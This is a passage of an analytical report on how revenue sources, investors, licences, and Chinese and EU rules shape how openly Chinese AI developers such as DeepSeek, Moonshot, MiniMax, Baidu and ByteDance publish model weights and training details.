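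ByteDance gains from sharing a tool such as verl because outsiders find its faults and add features. It would gain less from releasing the model behind Doubao, its chatbot, which had 226 million monthly users at the end of 2025 and doesn't need the publicity. ByteDance also competes for researchers, who want to publish, so papers and tools are a fairly inexpensive way to attract them. This pattern fits the ideas that companies publish to recruit researchers and that they guard what earns them money. It counts against the idea that a company with other income has little reason for secrecy.

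### Baidu changed course in 2025

Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 the company released its ERNIE 4.5 models openly. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to competition, since successful open models with permissive licences had put pressure on other developers to follow.

The timing supports that explanation. Baidu had income from search and a cloud business both before and after the change, so neither can explain why Baidu changed course in 2025. The market changed in January of that year, when DeepSeek released R1 and customers could get a strong reasoning model for free.

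Baidu launched its chatbot ERNIE Bot in early 2023, so it was not a late entrant. Its case suggests that companies also publish to win back lost attention. As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether Baidu has been as open about its newer flagship models.

### DeepSeek had money from another business too

DeepSeek published its reports on V3, R1 and V4 before it had outside investors. The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for its work, so DeepSeek did not have to earn its costs back from its models straight away. In this respect it was more like Meituan or Xiaomi than Moonshot.

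DeepSeek also put little effort into sales. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found only one sales position among the company's 47 vacancies. White estimates that its business team has fewer than ten of its roughly 300 people. DeepSeek's record therefore supports the idea that income from other sources encourages openness, but weakens the claim that large companies are more open than startups.

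DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including around 20 billion yuan from its founder, Liang. His share of the round should help him keep control over what DeepSeek publishes.

Investors do not seem to have caused the gaps in DeepSeek's reports. DeepSeek left out V4's GPU-hours in April, before the May meeting, although early funding talks could have influenced the omission. Its score on Islam and Zaman's pre-training indicators had been falling since V3, in 2024. Its September 2026 report on V4.1-Flash, the first on a new model after the round, still described weaknesses and dropped components. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will probably keep releasing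 its most advanced models openly.

DeepSeek is less open about its business. 刘 quotes an investor who rated its technology among the best in the world but declined to invest, partly because the company had not disclosed enough about how it would make money or how investors could sell their shares. After the transcript leaked, Liang reportedly paused a new funding round and postponed plans to list on the stock market, according to ChinaTalk.

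### Moonshot became more guarded as its sales grew

White reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $200 million in April 2026. This revenue comes from subscriptions and similar regular payments, so most of it probably depends on access to Kimi. That gives Moonshot good reason to worry about other companies selling the same model.

Moonshot's licences suggest that it worries about other companies hosting its models. The 2025 licence for K2 required very large commercial users to display the model's name but let them host it. The 2026 licence for K3 also requires larger companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

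Moonshot disclosed K2's token count and chips but withheld both for K3. Growing sales could also explain this change, though export controls are another plausible reason for not disclosing the chips.

Moonshot became more closed in some ways, but by November 2026 it had released the weights of K3.1 Pro, its newest flagship. This differs from White's description of a common compromise, with Moonshot as an example, in which developers release strong models but sell access to their very best ones. Moonshot may see the weights as good publicity and the training details as the part worth protecting.

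### MiniMax before and after its listing

MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In 2025, it had published full reports on MiniMax-01 and M1 and a blog post on why M2 went back to full attention. It continued to publish research in 2026, with a paper on sparse attention, but as of December 2026 it is unconfirmed whether it has published a full report on a flagship model released after the listing.

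MiniMax may be able to release its language models because it earns most of its revenue from consumer products. Wu and colleagues report that products such as the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo brought in about 70% of its revenue in 2024 and 2025. Someone who downloads an M-series model doesn't get the apps or their users. White found that MiniMax kept its most capable video and image models behind paid access.

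ByteDance and MiniMax behave alike, even though one is a giant and the other a startup. Both share work that brings them attention or outside help and keep private the models that support their main products. In this case, what a company sells seems to affect its disclosures more than its size does.

### Large companies own parts of the startups

The two groups are also not fully separate. According to 刘, Tencent put about 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first round. At the valuations of 325 to 400 billion yuan given by 刘 and Jiang, that is a stake of about 2.5% to 3%. Reports in October 2026 again named Tencent as a backer of DeepSeek, but the terms are unconfirmed.

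Tencent has also invested in Moonshot, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, and in MiniMax, according to White, so it has backed all three startups. White adds that Meituan's venture arm led a $2 billion funding round for Moonshot in 2026.

Tencent's 3% stake in DeepSeek probably gives it little say over DeepSeek's reports, but it gives Tencent a reason to want DeepSeek to do well. Tencent already benefits from DeepSeek's openness, because it based part of Hy4's attention design on DeepSeek's published work. Researchers also move between startups and large companies. Luo Fuli worked at DeepSeek before she joined Xiaomi and may have brought some of DeepSeek's publishing habits with her.

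The Chinese state also owns roughly 0.3% of DeepSeek through a national AI fund, which invested about 0.98 billion yuan. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes DeepSeek as "partially state-owned" and says its valuation partly reflects an expectation of state support. But Liang told investors that the government wouldn't give DeepSeek a cent if it failed.

### What governments and stock exchanges require

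Chinese rules require companies to disclose much more to regulators than to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must register its algorithm and pass a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. During an inspection, officials can ask for the sources, size and types of the training data. The public sees mainly lists of approved services and registered algorithms, with the company's name and a short description of what each is used for.

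Baidu, ByteDance and MiniMax were among the first companies cleared, in August 2023. Outsiders can't check how complete any company's filing was, because the filings are not public. The measures also apply to services, not published weights, so they don't explain why a developer writes a technical report.

The Chinese government encourages openness but doesn't require it. Luong traces official support for open-source AI to a 2017 national plan and notes that Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in it. Using Epoch AI's data, she counts 337 open Chinese models by 2025, up from 32 in 2022. The American total rose from 213 to 622. Policy may have helped, but the release of ChatGPT and the success of Meta's Llama models gave developers other reasons to build open models in those years.

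Meinhardt and colleagues find that most of this state support consists of favourable conditions rather than direct subsidies, and that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state help. Graylin and colleagues report that heads of Chinese AI laboratories said in July 2026 that the government was not pressing them to close their models. They themselves think openness has more to do with business than with politics. The press reported that month that officials were considering export restrictions on the most advanced models. Such restrictions could force developers to keep their best weights in China, and developers might also cut technical details from their reports.

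Official policy encourages companies to release open weights, and all nine have released at least some. Because the government encourages large companies and startups alike, its support can't easily explain why some large companies publish more. It also does little to encourage either group to disclose data sources, GPU-hours or failed experiments.

The European Union's rule could reveal the most about training data. Its AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including open-weight models, to publish a summary of the training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones.

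In the European Commission's template, developers list large public datasets, the most heavily used web domains, and the models that generated synthetic data, and state whether they used licensed or customers' data. The Chinese reports omit most of this information. But developers give the amount of text only as a broad range, and everything above 10 trillion tokens falls into one range, so even a complete summary would not reveal K3's token count.

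As of December 2026, none of the nine companies is confirmed to have published such a summary. A developer can try to avoid the duty by not offering a model in the EU, and Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large excluded the EU. Hy4's standard Apache 2.0 licence doesn't exclude it, so Tencent would find it harder to argue that the rule doesn't apply to Hy4.

Stock exchanges require companies to publish their finances and main business risks, but not how they train their models. Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi, Meituan and MiniMax are all listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax's filings reveal the most about AI because AI is its whole business. Epoch AI's analysis of MiniMax's research computing relied on spending figures from the listing. Tencent's and Meituan's accounts also cover businesses such as games, advertising and deliveries, so investors can't tell how much Hy4 or LongCat cost.

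Stock exchange rules can even make information about a private company public. Three listed Chinese companies had to disclose their indirect stakes in DeepSeek, and 刘 used those disclosures to estimate that the company was worth 325 to 351 billion yuan.

### Why nine companies cannot settle the cause

Even the difference in data disclosure could be chance. It is known for seven of the nine companies whether they gave at least one share of their training mixture. Five did, and the two that did not, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are both startups. If two of the seven had been picked at random, the probability that both would be startups is

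(3 × 2) / (7 × 6) = 1/7, or about 14%.

A larger sample might show a clear difference, but the cause would still be hard to find. The large companies are older and richer than the startups, have more customers and depend less on selling models. Three startups are too few to isolate the effect of any one of these differences. DeepSeek, for instance, had income from another business, an unusual founder and a small sales team, and any of these could explain its openness.

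The choice of companies may also affect the answer. The comparison omits many large Chinese companies, and those that train models without writing about them attract little attention. If the six were chosen partly because their reports are well known, they will look more open than large companies in general.

Changes within one company are more informative than comparisons between companies, because a company's founder, culture and main business usually stay the same. But Baidu opened its models just after R1 had changed the market, and Moonshot withheld information about K3's chips while both its sales and the pressure from export controls were growing. In each case, at least two possible causes changed at about the same time.

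A stronger test would compare the last full report before a stock-market listing with the first one after it, for many developers in several countries. If developers that depend on selling access to their models became more secretive after listing and the others did not, that would be good evidence that they withhold information to avoid losing sales. MiniMax and Z.ai listed in January 2026, and Moonshot has considered a listing, so some of the cases needed may soon exist.
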